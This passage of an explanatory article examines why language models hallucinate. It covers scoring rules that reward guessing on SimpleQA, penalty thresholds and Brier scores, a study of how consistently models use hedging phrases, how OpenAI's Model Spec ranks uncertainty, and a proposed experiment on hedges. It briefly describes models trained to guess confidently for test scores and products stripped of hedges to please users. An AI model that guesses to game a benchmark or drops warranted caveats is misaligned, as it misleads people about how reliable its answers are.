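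Some errors arise even earlier, when a model learns from a large body of text. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage. Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know a birthday, but developers who train for high test scores have little reason to teach it that.

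Results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much the scoring matters. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports the figures in the first three columns for two of the company's 2025 models. The last two columns apply different scoring rules to those figures.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with no penalty | Score with one point off per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
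| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |

o4-mini ranks higher on ordinary scoring because it got two more questions right out of every 100 than the other model, but it also got 49 more wrong. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would be enough to reverse the ranking.

Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to change, because adding a few special tests for made-up answers would leave the incentive to guess in all the others. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* describes their proposal to deduct points for wrong answers but not for "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k ÷ (1 + k). That threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty.

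This would reward a model for abstaining at the right times but not for hedging at them, because "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra" earns the same point as "Canberra". To reward informative hedges, a test has to score the model's stated confidence. One long-established way is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), where lower is better. A model with a 70% chance of being right will average 0.21 if it states 70%, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.30 if it claims certainty, so it scores best by stating its actual chance of being right.

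The reward models described earlier learn from human raters and penalise hedges, so, like the tests, they discourage models from hedging. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the problem gets worse when developers use another language model to grade the answers.

### Whether a model's words reflect its confidence

Even a model with a good internal estimate of its own uncertainty may not choose words that convey it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) examined 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. Because a model may use "perhaps" differently from people, the paper tested only whether each model used each phrase consistently.

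To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they had the model answer the same question several more times and counted how many new answers contradicted the sentence. They then averaged this confidence over all sentences containing a given phrase, such as "I think".

Within one set of questions, a model's average confidence when it used a phrase predicted its confidence in new sentences with that phrase to within 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. When the average came from a different set of questions, the error grew to between 12 and 29 points. The averages for different phrases were also close together. A user who learned what a model meant by "probably" in history questions could badly misjudge its confidence in medical ones.

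Most models kept their phrases in roughly the same order of confidence from one set of questions to another, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between orderings was 0.86 when the researchers counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase, and 0.39 when they left it out. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. For now, it may be safer to rely on whether a model hedges than on which hedge it uses.

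Consistency is only a proxy for accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Because models use hedging words loosely, developers could measure confidence separately and attach a fixed phrase to each level. Steyvers and colleagues matched wording to models' confidence in this way, which helped readers spot wrong answers.

### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the damage from mistakes such as a wrong medication dose. It also ranks instructions by authority. Even hints from the context can override rules at the lowest level, called guidelines, while only an explicit instruction can override a user-level rule.

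*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline and "Do not lie" as a user-level rule in the February 2025 version of the spec. Under that ranking, a company that built a product on OpenAI's models could have them leave out hedges. This makes sense if the company knows its users, since the point at which a hedge does more good than harm depends on how serious mistakes are and how people react. But the company may also remove hedges because it finds that they put customers off.

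OpenAI has revised the document several times since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on August 18, 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle questions that rest on a false assumption. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another update on October 29 that gave clearer guidance on topics such as human intent and oversight.

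Models' behaviour can differ from the rules written for them. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target and does not claim that its models already meet it. The company also changes its models in response to user feedback, which it gave in March 2026 as the reason GPT-5.3 Instant would produce fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing". Removing caveats improves decisions if the caveats were mostly on right answers and harms decisions if they were mostly on wrong ones, but OpenAI didn't specify in the release notes which was the case.

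### A test developers could run

A developer could find out with an experiment. Participants would answer questions that resemble those the product normally gets, with small rewards for accuracy, and the researchers would randomly assign them to four groups:

- no AI
- the AI's answers without hedges
- the same answers with the model's own hedges
- the same answers with the same number of hedges, shuffled at random across them

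Participants could also search the web or consult a second chatbot that never hedges and is right slightly less often. The main outcome would be the accuracy of their final answers, whatever sources they used. If hedges drove people to the second chatbot, researchers could measure the resulting loss of accuracy, which they can't do in experiments with a single adviser. They would also log which sources people used and how long they took.

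| Comparison | What a difference in accuracy would reveal |
|---|---|
| Unhedged AI and no AI | Whether the AI's answers help at all |
| Model's own hedges and no hedges | The overall effect of hedging |
| Shuffled hedges and no hedges | The effect of general caution, wherever the hedges fall |
| Model's own hedges and shuffled hedges | The value of where the model puts its hedges |

The last comparison matters most for deciding what to work on. If shuffled hedges help as much as the model's own, people are benefiting from a reminder that AI makes mistakes, and improving the uncertainty signal won't add much unless the improvement is large. If shuffled hedges do harm and the model's own hedges help, people are benefiting from where the model places its hedges, and the developer should try to improve that placement.

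An experiment comparing hedged and decisive advice should use an AI that makes mistakes at about the same rate as in real use. Adding extra mistakes would make the experiment cheaper but bias it in favour of hedging, as in studies where the AI was right only half the time. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 85% to 87%, the experiment would need about 4,700 independent answers per group. With 20 questions per person, each group would need about 235 people, and in practice more, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

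A developer could also use the shuffled group to estimate a and b in the break-even rule, since its hedges fall on right and wrong answers alike. If the AI were wrong 10% of the time and hedged on 15% of its answers, 4,700 answers would include only about 70 wrong ones with a hedge. The estimate of how often people accept those answers would be accurate only to within about 12 percentage points either way, which is too rough to set a threshold. Setting one would require several times as many participants, still a tiny fraction of a popular chatbot's users.
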